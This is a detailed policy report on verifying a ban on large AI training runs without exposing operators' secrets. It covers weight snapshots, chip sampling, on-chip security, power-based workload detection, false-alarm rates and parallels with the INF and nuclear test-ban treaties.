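An inspector inside a declared data center can count the chips but cannot see what they are calculating. The operator could show what it ran by handing over its code, data and models, but competitors and foreign governments would like to steal those. Researchers have therefore been designing ways for an operator to prove that it did no forbidden training while keeping its work secret.

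Having operators report the size of each training run would not be enough, because they can lie, and the evidence of a lie would be in the files they want to protect.

### Snapshots and training records

Much of this research builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) by Yonadav Shavit, named after a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. The scheme uses the fact that a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, sit in the chips' memory during a run and keep changing. A snapshot of the weights therefore belongs to one moment in one run. The check has six steps:

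1. At random times, software built into each AI chip takes a snapshot of the weights in memory and stores a hash of it. A hash is a short digital fingerprint. Nobody can work back from it to the weights, but different weights give a different hash.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the code and a series of saved copies of the weights. A hash of the transcript commits the developer to that version without revealing it.
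3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check that nobody has tampered with them and collect the stored hashes.
4. The developer has to show which point in which transcript each hash came from.
5. A computer cluster that both sides trust reruns randomly chosen segments of the training. If the transcript is honest, the rerun turns one saved copy of the weights into something very close to the next. (Small differences remain because chips working in parallel round numbers slightly differently.)
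6. The cluster adds up the computation and reports whether the run broke the limit.

The inspectors go home with some hashes and an answer. The weights and data go only to the trusted cluster.

The recordkeeping covers much more than the ban does. Shavit points out that developers need transcripts for every run on the sampled chips, including small ones. A hash from a lawful experiment can't be told apart from a hash from a forbidden run until somebody explains it. A research group that trained a modest model on one of these chips would have to keep full records, and perhaps submit them to the cluster, even though the ban does not cover its work.

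Another unsolved technical problem with the scheme is that a developer might forge a transcript that passes the reruns but does not describe what the chips did. Baker and colleagues therefore say a check must establish that the declared work produces the claimed result, and that nobody could fake the record without doing the work. Reruns test the first requirement. Researchers have proposed extra tests for the second, but it is unclear which would be enough. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement mathematically while revealing nothing else, would avoid the need for a shared cluster, but Shavit judged them too inefficient for training runs of this size.

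### How many chips to check

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden run uses 1 percent of a fleet, a randomly chosen chip has a 99 percent chance of not being part of it, and the chance that *n* checks all miss the run is 0.99ⁿ. With 299 checks that chance is 0.0495, so the inspectors have slightly more than a 95 percent chance of catching the run.

The same 299 checks would be enough for a fleet of 100,000 chips or 20 million, as long as the violator used 1 percent of them. But a training run doesn't need more chips when the fleet is larger. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 4,000 H100s for a year, and those 4,000 are harder to find in a larger fleet because they make up a smaller share of it.

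| H100s in the fleet | Share used by a run on 4,000 | Checks for a 95 percent chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 10 percent | 29 |
| 400,000 | 1 percent | 299 |
| 4 million | 0.1 percent | About 3,000 |
| 20 million | 0.02 percent | About 15,000 |

Shavit's estimates rise with the total number of chips for the same reason. Even 15,000 checks would take fewer trips than that, because inspectors could check many chips on one visit, and five American companies hold most of the world's AI computing power.

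A violator in a hurry is easier to catch because finishing sooner takes more chips. The same run needs 48,000 chips to finish in a month, and if every chip keeps a year of hashes, checking about 1,250 of the 20 million chips would probably find one of them. If chips kept only their latest hashes, inspectors would find no evidence of a run that ended before they arrived.

All these figures assume that the inspectors have a complete list of chips and that the operator cannot predict which ones they will choose. A chip missing from the list cannot be selected, however many checks the inspectors make.

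The check has to be reliable too. If it detects a misused chip only half the time, inspectors need 598 checks instead of 299. If the violator can evade it every time, no number of checks is enough. False alarms would mostly affect lawful users. If 1 percent of innocent chips failed the check because of lost records or faulty hardware, 299 checks of a fleet with no misused chips would produce about three false alarms, and each would give inspectors a reason to look more closely at lawful work.

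Sampling greatly reduces how much anyone examines. In a fleet of 400,000 chips, inspectors would examine less than 0.1 percent. But sampling doesn't reduce how much everyone has to record, since nobody knows in advance which chips the inspectors will pick.

### Chips that report on themselves

Shavit's snapshots are only as trustworthy as the chip that takes them. Baker and colleagues treat security features inside the chip as one of six possible layers of verification. Two others use devices outside the chip, with one relying on network taps and the other on sensors that measure things like power use. The remaining three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. In principle, each layer could verify an agreement without the others, and using several would protect against the failure of one.

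To verify compliance, a layer has to show that declared jobs happened as described, that they obeyed the rules, that the declared machines did nothing else, and that nobody has undeclared machines. A violator will exploit whichever of these checks is weakest. Baker and colleagues consider a wide range of rules, including mandatory safety tests and limits on military models. A narrow ban requires less checking, since inspectors only have to compare a run's total FLOP with the limit.

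The on-chip layer begins with secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, confirming which code and data produced the result. Another feature, confidential computing, keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware. An inspector's test can run there on the operator's data, and only the result comes out. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that works on privacy technology.

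Existing chips probably could not withstand a determined government. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. These products mainly protect customers from one another and from outside hackers, whereas a treaty inspector has to worry about the data center's owner. Chinese inspectors who relied on Nvidia chips in an American data center would also have to trust an American chip designer.

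Some flaws are built into the chip, so a software update cannot fix them. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Large training runs also use thousands of chips. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, confidential computing on the H100 did not cover jobs that ran on several chips at once, though Nvidia had said a later generation would.

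### Watching the chips from outside

Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these difficulties. Engineers can design them purely for security, and operators can add some of them to chips they already own.

A network tap copies a random sample of the data that moves between servers. A secured processor then compares the sample with the job that the operator declared, so no inspector has to read the traffic. If the traffic is encrypted, the operator also has to give the processor the key. The tap takes only a sample because storing everything would be impractical, since a single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in between 0.1 and 10 seconds. Taps between individual chips would reveal more than taps between servers, but they would require changes to some of the most advanced and closely guarded hardware in the industry.

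The hardest part is comparing a sample of traffic with the declared program to show that the traffic came from that program and nothing else. Nobody has a complete method for doing this.

Harack and colleagues propose recording a commitment to the data instead, a short string that works like the hash of a transcript. Confidential computing on the chips or new hardware in the network could produce the commitments. Either way, the operator later submits the real data to a neutral data center, which checks that the data matches the commitments and that the work obeyed the rules. The 2026 proposal for fingerprinting all of a cluster's traffic takes a similar approach.

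The network version has the practical advantage that its devices do not need the most advanced chip factories, so rival governments could make them together or examine each other's. Harack and colleagues think designing, building and deploying devices of this general kind might take as little as several months of focused work. They are less sure about the traffic scheme in particular, and say its cost and difficulty at scale need more research.

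Sensors that measure power, heat or electromagnetic signals are simpler, and operators could install them without interrupting their work. They can suggest that a chip did more than its owner declared, but only within a margin of error.

Any device that a foreign government helps install could also be used to spy. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple public design, scan the finished devices, take some apart and limit how much data each can send. An operator might have to do this for many devices, because precise measurements might need a sensor for every chip.

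### A computer room that both sides guard

Most of these designs need somewhere to run the final tests that both sides trust, because the operator will not send its model to the inspectors' computers and the inspectors will not trust a result produced on the operator's computers.

Baker and colleagues resolve this by dividing control. The inspectors supply the machines and secure them against tampering, while the operator controls the room around them. The operator's guards stop anyone from carrying out a storage drive, and a metal cage can block radio signals. The operator also monitors the connection to the outside and limits how much information leaves. For a narrow ban, the inspectors' machines could send out a message as short as "pass" or "fail". Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call a facility that both sides trust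 "a tall order".

Someone also has to decide what the machines test. If fixed software decides, each side can study the tests in advance, but the programmers have to anticipate every way of cheating. Human auditors can investigate anything odd, but they learn more about the data center's work each time they see an intermediate result. Baker and colleagues mention isolating volunteer auditors to limit leaks. AI auditors might eventually offer a better compromise, since their owners can erase the AI's memory after the inspection.

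### Accounting for every chip-hour

An operator can also show that its chips had too little unaccounted-for time to carry out a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry of everything the chips did. Inspectors verify enough of it that the unverified hours could not add up to a violation.

At a site with 10,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 40 percent of the chip-hours in a year. If inspectors can account for more than 60 percent of the chip-hours, too few remain for such a run. To enforce the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to account for more than 99.6 percent. Sensors and partial reruns may be accurate enough for the higher limit but far too inaccurate for the lower one, where an error of 0.4 percent would be as large as the run itself.

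A company could combine leftover hours from different sites. If it had ten such sites and could spread one run across all of them, each site could leave less than 4 percent unexplained under the higher limit. Scher and Thiergart expect a violator to train across many sites, so they think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

The operator can also cheat by exaggerating how much computing a lawful job used. It might declare 1,000 chip-hours for a job that efficient code would finish in 500, and use the other 500 for something else. Inspectors therefore need their own estimate of how fast each job should run, and making such estimates remains an open research problem.

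Inspectors could check some jobs without rerunning them. They can confirm cryptocurrency mining almost instantly from its output. They can also ask whether a declaration makes sense. Baker and colleagues give the example of a big AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

### Cables, seals and cameras

Inspectors can do some checks without reading any data. Scher and Thiergart are especially hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry chatbot answers, which are short, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during ordinary large-scale training. Inspectors would look at the cables and networking equipment and would not need access to code.

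One such group would take about 31 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP by itself, but less than four months to reach 10²⁴. The method therefore works much better for a high limit than a low one.

Limiting connection speeds also works only if training methods continue to need fast connections. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. One project, INTELLECT-1, synchronized its computers only once every 38 minutes. Inspectors could respond by slowing the links further, but this could interfere with scientific computing, which may also need fast connections. Ansari found no published estimate of a speed limit that would stop the most advanced training without disrupting other high-performance computing.

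Seals and cameras mostly protect the other checks. The IAEA already uses cameras designed to reveal tampering, and similar ones could confirm that nobody has removed chips or interfered with a sensor. More ambitious designs put an AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. If someone breaks in, the enclosure can erase the secret data it holds or disable the chip. The second processor could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared job and report only whether they match. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

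The next table shows what inspectors would learn if each method worked as intended.

| Method | What inspectors learn | What stays hidden | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and reruns | Hashes, and whether the records pass | Weights, data and code | Forged transcripts |
| Certificates from the chip | Whether signed job records meet the rules | Weights, data and code | Insecure chips |
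| Network taps | Whether traffic fits the declared job | The traffic itself | No complete method of analysis |
| Power and heat sensors | Roughly how much work the chips did | Weights, data and code | Imprecision |
| Sealed enclosures | Whether someone broke in, and whether the job matches | Contents of the chip's memory | Security against physical attack |
| Slow external links | How the chips are connected | Everything on the chips | Training with little communication |
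| Cameras and chip counts | Building layout, equipment and staff movements | Everything on the chips | No evidence of what the chips do |

### Which methods are ready

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-related methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rated each on a four-step scale from deployable now to speculative. The ratings are Ansari's judgments based on published sources, and where those sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. As of April 2026, the methods a treaty would need most were the least mature.

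Ansari's core set for a treaty has six methods, four of which still need research: FLOP meters on chips, proofs of training like Shavit's, sealed enclosures and hardware off-switches. The other two are physical inspection, which Ansari rates as deployable now, and control of the chip supply chain, which governments already practice in part. Ansari also considers chip registries and power monitoring useful for a treaty, and both are fairly close to ready. Governments already know how to count chips and enter buildings, so the gap is mainly in methods that show what a chip has been computing.

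An H100 already has a FLOP meter that counts the chip's operations, but it may not be secure enough to verify a narrow ban. Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and someone who controls the chip's software may be able to interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that governance features built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, and puts the total at six to eight years or more.

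Chip production may be less concentrated by then. Ansari estimates that governments could lose the leverage to require such features by about 2032 on a pessimistic view, or 2036 on an optimistic one.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic and expect workable checks within a few years. The timelines differ in large part because Ansari assumes that new chips gradually replace old ones, while Harack and colleagues would add equipment to existing data centers. That makes the shorter timeline plausible, but nobody has tested the necessary devices against a hostile government at the scale required.

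Ansari also argues that protection need not be perfect. A government laboratory could probably cut into one chip and alter it, but altering thousands would be impractical. If tampering leaves marks, inspectors can find it by examining a sample. A secret flaw that the designer or factory adds to every chip is more worrying, because all the chips in the sample would look the same.

### Why the methods available now intrude more

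Scher and Thiergart observe that greater physical access can often make up for missing technology. Governments could therefore start checking soon, but inspectors would see more than they would if that technology existed.

Governments could check a chip's location remotely by having computers at known places send it a coded challenge and time its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such computers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Governments would learn roughly where the chip was and nothing about the building. Without this technology, inspectors have to walk through the data center, count the equipment, install cameras and come back to check them.

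To check the computing itself, a trusted cluster or sealed processor can examine the private data and pass on only an answer. Without such a machine, a person has to examine the data, and nobody can erase that person's memory afterward. Managed access can hide irrelevant rooms and screens, but it helps less when the secret and the evidence are in the same file. Scher and Thiergart suggest that temporary access to code could help inspectors recognize jobs from outside measurements. Even brief access might reveal a valuable training method.

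Interviews and whistleblower programs are also available sooner than most of the hardware, but they intrude on people instead of files. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. An inspector who interviewed everyone who worked on such a model would question hundreds of people about lawful work. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to a narrow, agreed list.

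More sophisticated methods are not always less intrusive, however. Slowing a cable is crude and reduces the operator's flexibility, but it reveals almost nothing to inspectors. Some of the advanced proposals would let outsiders control chips as well as check them. A chip that needs a regularly renewed license could reveal very little about its work, but whoever issued the licenses could shut it down. Ansari expects many countries to reject that arrangement. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting inspectors see the licenses but not refuse them.

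An agreement signed in the next year or two would have to begin with the cruder checks. It could require inspectors to give up access to code once a trusted cluster was working, but by then they would have spent years reading it. A high training limit would reduce this problem from the start, because inspectors could leave many more chip-hours unexplained and would have less reason to ask for the code.

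## Telling training from other computing by power and usage data

Inspectors would have less reason to ask for code if they could tell what kind of job a chip was running from signals such as power use, without reading its data. Researchers call this workload classification. Three studies tested it on real chips in 2026 and got good results on a small scale. In a large data center, though, even rare false alarms could still lead inspectors to ask for code.

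### Why training leaves a trace

Each training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of data through the model. In the backward pass, it calculates how to change each weight, which takes about twice as much computation. Then it updates the weights. Inference has only the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it.

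The phases also draw different amounts of power. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so power use dips briefly. When thousands of chips train one model, they calculate at the same time and then all slow down while they exchange results, often about once a second. Scher and Thiergart note that the data center's power use swung by tens of megawatts while Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large model.

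### Three tests on real chips

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman, who works at MIRI, and Tajdari took nine readings once a second from Nvidia chips, which already report them. The readings included power draw, temperature and memory use, and covered 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the rest were other work such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They built a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, to decide whether each 30-second stretch was training. It classified 98.2 percent of stretches correctly and mislabeled 3.06 percent of non-training stretches as training.

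The classifier had to use changes in the readings over time, because a chip can work as hard at inference as in training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 setups that involved no training. In 101 of them, the chip's arithmetic per byte of data moved was within the range for training.

The chip itself reports these readings, so inspectors have to trust it. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this by clamping a current probe around the power cable of one H200, a successor to the H100. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle chip. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models it had not seen before.

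Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also measured the current of one H200, but modeled only the permitted states: a small language model processing prompts and generating answers, and an idle chip. The detector flagged anything unlike those recordings. Kimpson then hid training episodes of five seconds to four minutes among the permitted inference. The detector caught all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, excluding episodes that began while an alarm was already on.

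There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm went off. It ran inference for less than half an hour with no false alarms, which is too short a test to rule out a true rate during inference as high as about six an hour.

Deliberate disguise lowered some of the detection rates:

| Study | Largest setup tested | Detection of disguised training |
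|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Eight chips, training models of up to 70 billion parameters | 92.2 percent on average for unfamiliar disguises, 42.6 percent for the hardest |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One chip, models of up to 21 billion parameters | 48 to 88 percent for the hardest, or at least 98 percent with a second test |
| Kimpson | One chip, a model of 168 million parameters | At least 99.9 percent of five-second windows |

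Kimpson's figure may make detection look easier than it is, because the study did not include the disguise that the other two studies had the most trouble detecting. It also did not test disguises that were adapted to the detector.

### Looking for training or for anything undeclared

The classifiers in the first two studies raise an alarm when a job resembles training, whereas an alarm from Kimpson's detector means only that the job does not resemble the declared work. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI jobs, the detector was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. A classifier that Kimpson built for comparison raised no alarms on the same jobs.

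With a detector of undeclared work, inspectors do not have to anticipate every way of cheating, and a violator has to imitate particular jobs closely, which is harder than just looking unlike training. A classifier can mislabel lawful work that was missing from its examples, and making it harder to fool can increase these errors. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published data. The version that had learned from disguised training labeled all of Kimpson's prompt-reading inference as training, while the version without those examples mislabeled only 2.4 percent. Kimpson's equipment was somewhat different, which may have contributed to the errors.

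A narrow ban forbids only large training runs, but both kinds of detector would also flag small ones. AI companies run many small training experiments, so an alarm at a research site could be on for much of the day without anyone breaking the ban. The detectors would be most useful at sites where the operator has promised to do only inference.

Adding small training runs to the list of permitted work would not solve this. In Kimpson's tests, a detector trained to treat some training as permitted could stop flagging similar training. A large run's power draw, measured at a single chip, may look much like a small run's.

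To tell training from other computing, inspectors need to know how much computing took place. Power readings are a poor measure of this because the energy needed for one operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the problem on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* In the worst case, inspectors with only a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100 percent because a chip does more operations per second in some number formats than in the declared one.) The uncertainty fell to 5.9 percent when inspectors had much more access, including the ability to rerun declared work.

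If the same percentages held for a site with 10,000 H100s, the lower percentage would allow roughly 2×10²⁵ to 4×10²⁵ FLOP a year to go undetected. Inspectors could then rule out a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at that site, but not one of 10²⁴ FLOP. This calculation assumes a perfect meter and some other way to confirm that the declared work took place.

### What the operator has to reveal

Kimpson's approach builds on Scher and Thiergart's idea of temporary access to code. The operator runs its most common permitted jobs while inspectors look at the code and record the chips' power use, network traffic and other signals. After that, the inspectors need only the signals, as long as those match the recordings. If the signals change significantly, the inspectors can look at the code again.

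Each entry on the list can be specific. Scher and Thiergart's example is inference on Llama 3 70B, with its weights stored as 8-bit numbers, on a cluster of 128 H100s. Inspectors with a full list would know which models a company runs and how it runs them. From updates to the list, they would learn when the company introduced a new model or changed its software, perhaps before its customers knew.

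The list does not have to reveal what customers ask. Scher and Thiergart expect a model to produce much the same signals whether it answers questions about sports or cybersecurity, so inspectors could record it answering harmless questions. They also suggest inspectors could live at the site for a time, with limited contact with their home country. Inspectors might still have to see sensitive data if a later alarm suggested a violation.

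Leaving an activity off the list sets off the detector even if nobody is cheating. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the detector flagged all of it. A version based only on recordings of the chip writing answers was in alarm 99.97 percent of the time while the chip was idle. An operator therefore has to declare everything its chips do, including sitting idle.

That may be manageable at a site that runs a few popular models for months. It would be much harder in a research laboratory, where people try new methods every day and each might require another visit to inspect the code. The laboratory would disclose its newest ideas to show that it was not doing something else. Kimpson did not test how the recording work grows as the list gets longer.

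Inspectors would also have to repeat the recordings. One check by Kimpson, which used about four minutes of inference from a single day as the reference, flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. Recordings spread over several days worked much better, but someone has to supervise all of them to make sure they include no training.

Power and usage readings can reveal business secrets, though Rahman and Tajdari call theirs privacy-preserving because the readings contain no weights, data or code. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) read a chip's power and temperature about seven times a second to work out what kind of model it was running. They identified the model's family more than 89 percent of the time on average and could also determine details such as its number of layers. They were choosing among models they had already studied, so an unfamiliar private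 model might be harder to identify. A sealed processor could reduce the risk by analyzing the readings on site and sending out only alarms.

### How one alarm becomes 27,000

Inspectors could easily look into one false alarm every 8.8 hours. But that is the rate for one chip. Suppose it held for each chip at a site with 10,000 of them, and inspectors treated every alarm separately:

10,000 chips × 24 hours ÷ 8.8 hours per alarm ≈ 27,000 alarms a day

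If each took ten minutes to review, reviewing them all would take about 4,500 hours a day and require more than 500 inspectors at a site that might have broken no rules.

A classifier would not necessarily do better. At Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate, a chip that did no training would be flagged as training in about 88 of the 2,880 half-minutes in a day. For 10,000 such chips, that makes roughly 880,000 false alarms a day. Rahman and Tajdari point out that users can adjust how readily the classifier flags training. A regulator might accept more false alarms to catch more training, whereas a cloud company would want to bother fewer customers.

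The number of alarms affects privacy as well as cost. At Kimpson's rate, each chip would have an average of 2.7 false alarms a day. If they happened independently, about 93 percent of the chips would have at least one that day. An alarm does not show what the chip was doing, so to resolve it an inspector would have to ask for job records, and possibly for code and data. Even if inspectors could read code only after an alarm, they could therefore read the code of nearly every job at the site.

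Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but does not prove a violation. Scher and Thiergart leave open how much access an alarm should give inspectors and how often they may investigate. A treaty could follow the Additional Protocol and let the operator explain an alarm before inspectors investigate. It could also cap monthly code reviews, though inspectors would then have to leave some alarms unresolved.

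### Combining the evidence

Most of those 27,000 alarms would not be worth investigating separately, because a forbidden run needs many chips for a long time, while a false alarm usually involves one chip for a few seconds.

Inspectors could therefore wait to act until many chips trigger alarms at once. In Kimpson's test, an idle chip gave a false alarm at most about 0.1 percent of the time. At a site with 10,000 idle chips, that would mean at most about ten false alarms at any moment. A year-long training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 4,000 chips, and about 1,700 of them would trigger alarms even if the detector recognized only 42.6 percent of the training. A rule that required 100 simultaneous alarms would easily distinguish such a run from an idle site. It would miss runs on fewer than 100 chips, which matters under the MIRI draft's low limit but hardly at all under a limit of 10²⁶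 FLOP.

Counting alarms works only if the errors are mostly independent of one another. A software update could change the signals of thousands of chips on the same day and look like the start of a large training run. If a poor set of recordings caused false alarms 29 percent of the time, as in Kimpson's single-day check, about 2,900 of the 10,000 chips would trigger alarms at once. Inspectors could at least ask about the update as a single event instead of asking about each alarm separately.

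Inspectors could also wait longer before raising an alarm. Kimpson's detector normally required three suspicious windows out of five, with a new window starting each second. A stricter rule of five out of five still caught every episode. Inspectors don't need to detect a months-long training run within three seconds, so they could require hours of suspicious signals.

Another option is to measure the whole site's power use with one meter. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a detector that follows the roughly once-a-second rhythm of training, even when that rhythm speeds up or slows down. In simulations, it recognized at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings.

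At that setting, 1 percent of the five-minute readings would cause a false alarm, or about three a day. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the number of false alarms by combining a day's readings into a single running test, which raises an alarm only when the combined evidence is strong enough. This test produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. The strongest disguise they tried was still undetected after a day in 13 percent of simulated runs.

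The table applies these rates to one site with 10,000 chips.

| How inspectors count alarms | False alarms at the site |
|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, every half-minute on every chip | About 880,000 a day |
| Kimpson's detector, every chip separately | About 27,000 a day |
| One meter for the site, every five minutes separately | About 3 a day |
| One meter for the site, with a day's readings combined | About 1 every two years |

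The last method would produce only about two false alarms a day, even across 1,325 data centers, a high estimate of the number that draw more than 10 megawatts. An inspectorate could investigate those alarms without looking at much lawful code. A single meter would also reveal less about individual jobs than thousands of probes.

But these results come entirely from simulated data centers. The training simulation relies on published measurements, but the researchers designed the inference simulation themselves and have not compared it with real power readings. Some lawful jobs might also have a regular rhythm, such as processing a large batch of documents or repeating a scientific calculation. Smaller training and fine-tuning jobs used only about a tenth of the computing power in the simulations, but a laboratory that spent most of its time on lawful training would be much harder to judge.

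### From a few chips to a data center

None of the three studies on real chips used more than eight at once, and the largest training runs use tens of thousands. More chips might make detection easier, because they have to exchange a lot of data. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training on several chips, better than their average for single chips. But each of their multi-chip tests ran within one server, and they tested only Nvidia hardware. Google's and Amazon's AI chips may produce different signals.

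Inspectors also need readings they can trust. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current chips provide few such readings, and Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent tampering. External probes avoid this problem but require access to the equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp think a regulator would probably need a continuous presence at the site, so even a method that reveals little about the computing might require foreign inspectors in the building every day.

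Changes in how companies train models could cause more lasting difficulties. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempted answers, a program or another model scores them, and training then favors the better ones. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which writing the answers took from about 70 to more than 90 percent of the run. In the paper's own tests, it took 49 to 58 percent. The model writes these answers using the same software that serves customers, so the chips are doing inference for much of the run.

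Ansari warns that the line between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for rules as the two grow more alike. A treaty would have to say whether the computing used to generate practice answers counts toward the training limit. If it does, a detector that recognizes only weight updates could miss most of the computing that counts.

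## Inspection between rivals: missile plants, nuclear tests, and the United States and China

Inspectors can use a probe on a power cable only if the other country lets them into the building, but rival governments have accepted foreign inspectors and instruments before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors live beside their missile plants, and dozens of countries now host instruments that detect nuclear tests. Both arrangements check compliance with a ban while revealing very little else.

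### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of ground-launched missiles that included the Soviet SS-20. The Soviet Union had assembled SS-20s at a plant in Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, and was still assembling a permitted missile there, the SS-25. The two were hard to tell apart from outside because they had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters on similar railcars. But the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 meters long, and the SS-25's was 3.07 meters.

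*INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history, describes how the United States monitored the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk. Up to 30 American inspectors could live there for as long as 13 years, watch the gates day and night, and patrol the perimeter. They could weigh and measure any railcar big and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, and image the inside through its walls to find the missile's length and diameter. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and look inside. They could never enter the plant, so they did not see how the Soviet Union built its missiles.

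Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987. There was much less to check on the American side, because the United States was not making anything that looked like a banned missile, but the negotiators included Magna for reciprocity. An AI treaty could also end up with inspectors at sites nobody suspects, because a government that admits foreign inspectors will want to send some of its own.

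After the treaty's second year, both countries would lose the right to watch the gates if the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling a lookalike missile, and would regain it if assembly resumed. A similar rule would never end monitoring of ordinary AI chips, because the same chip can do both lawful and forbidden work.

Even this narrow check caused arguments. The two governments did not settle the details of the equipment and procedures until December 1989, about a year and a half after the inspectors arrived. In March 1990 they disagreed over whether CargoScan, the American X-ray machine for railcars, was ready to use. A missile left the site during the dispute, which Lifflander (2015) calls a rare low point for the treaty.

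Inspectors at the Votkinsk gate established only that one declared plant was not shipping banned missiles. To detect a secret assembly line in another city, the United States depended on satellites and other intelligence, along with the treaty's other inspections.

### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, but about 90 percent of its planned monitoring facilities are already working, according to *The International Monitoring System*, a page from the network's operator, the CTBTO. The full network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries.

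More than half of the CTBTO's stations, 170, measure shock waves in the ground. Another 11 detect underwater explosions, 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 test the air for radioactive material. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017.

The network that monitors for nuclear tests also records earthquakes, volcanic eruptions, meteors and whale song. Its coverage is about as broad as monitoring can be, but this extra data reveals hardly anything about people or companies. A government can host a seismic station without opening its laboratories or power plants to anyone.

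The North Korean record is encouraging, but it cannot show how many small, secret tests the network would miss. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The treaty allows inspections of suspicious sites, but only after it enters into force.

### Does AI training have an equivalent?

These checks worked because inspectors either had few places to watch or were looking for something large or unmistakable. AI training only partly meets those conditions.

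| | Missiles at Votkinsk | Nuclear tests | A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to look | The gates of one plant | Anywhere, from fixed stations | Any site or group of sites with enough chips |
| Telltale sign | Length and diameter | Shock waves, sound, radioactive particles | Chips, cooling and power use, much of it shared with lawful computing |
| What inspectors can ignore | Vehicles too small to hold a missile | Nearly all industry | Sites too small to finish the run |
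| What the activity produces | A missile | An explosion | A file |

The factories that make AI chips are the closest match to Votkinsk because there are so few of them. But an AI chip fits in a briefcase, so inspectors could not let small vehicles leave unchecked. They would have to count chips inside the factory or audit its production records, which is more access than the Americans had at Votkinsk.

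Checking what passes through the gate is even less useful at a data center. A model with a trillion parameters, stored as 8-bit numbers, takes up about a terabyte, and someone can carry it out on a drive in their pocket. The closest equivalent to a gate check is the proposal to fingerprint all the data that enters or leaves a cluster. Like the guards at Votkinsk, this system would monitor only the boundary. But inspectors could not ignore transfers below a certain size, so the system would have to record all the lawful traffic too.

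Opening a chip's case would not help either, because a chip looks the same whatever it is calculating, whereas an inspector could identify a missile by looking into its open canister.

Another difference is that a single SS-20 was a violation, whereas a training run becomes illegal only when its total computation passes the limit. An inspector who visited for a day could not tell a run that would stop at 9×10²⁵ FLOP from one that would continue to 1.1×10²⁶, so somebody has to keep a running total of the computation.

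The best candidate for a distinctive signal is the roughly once-a-second rhythm in a data center's power use. Unlike the shock wave from a nuclear test, it does not travel around the world, so inspectors need a meter at the site or readings from the utility. An operator can also smooth it with batteries or by running other work at the same time. Satellites can find large data centers without anyone's permission, but the images show only that a building could be used for a forbidden run.

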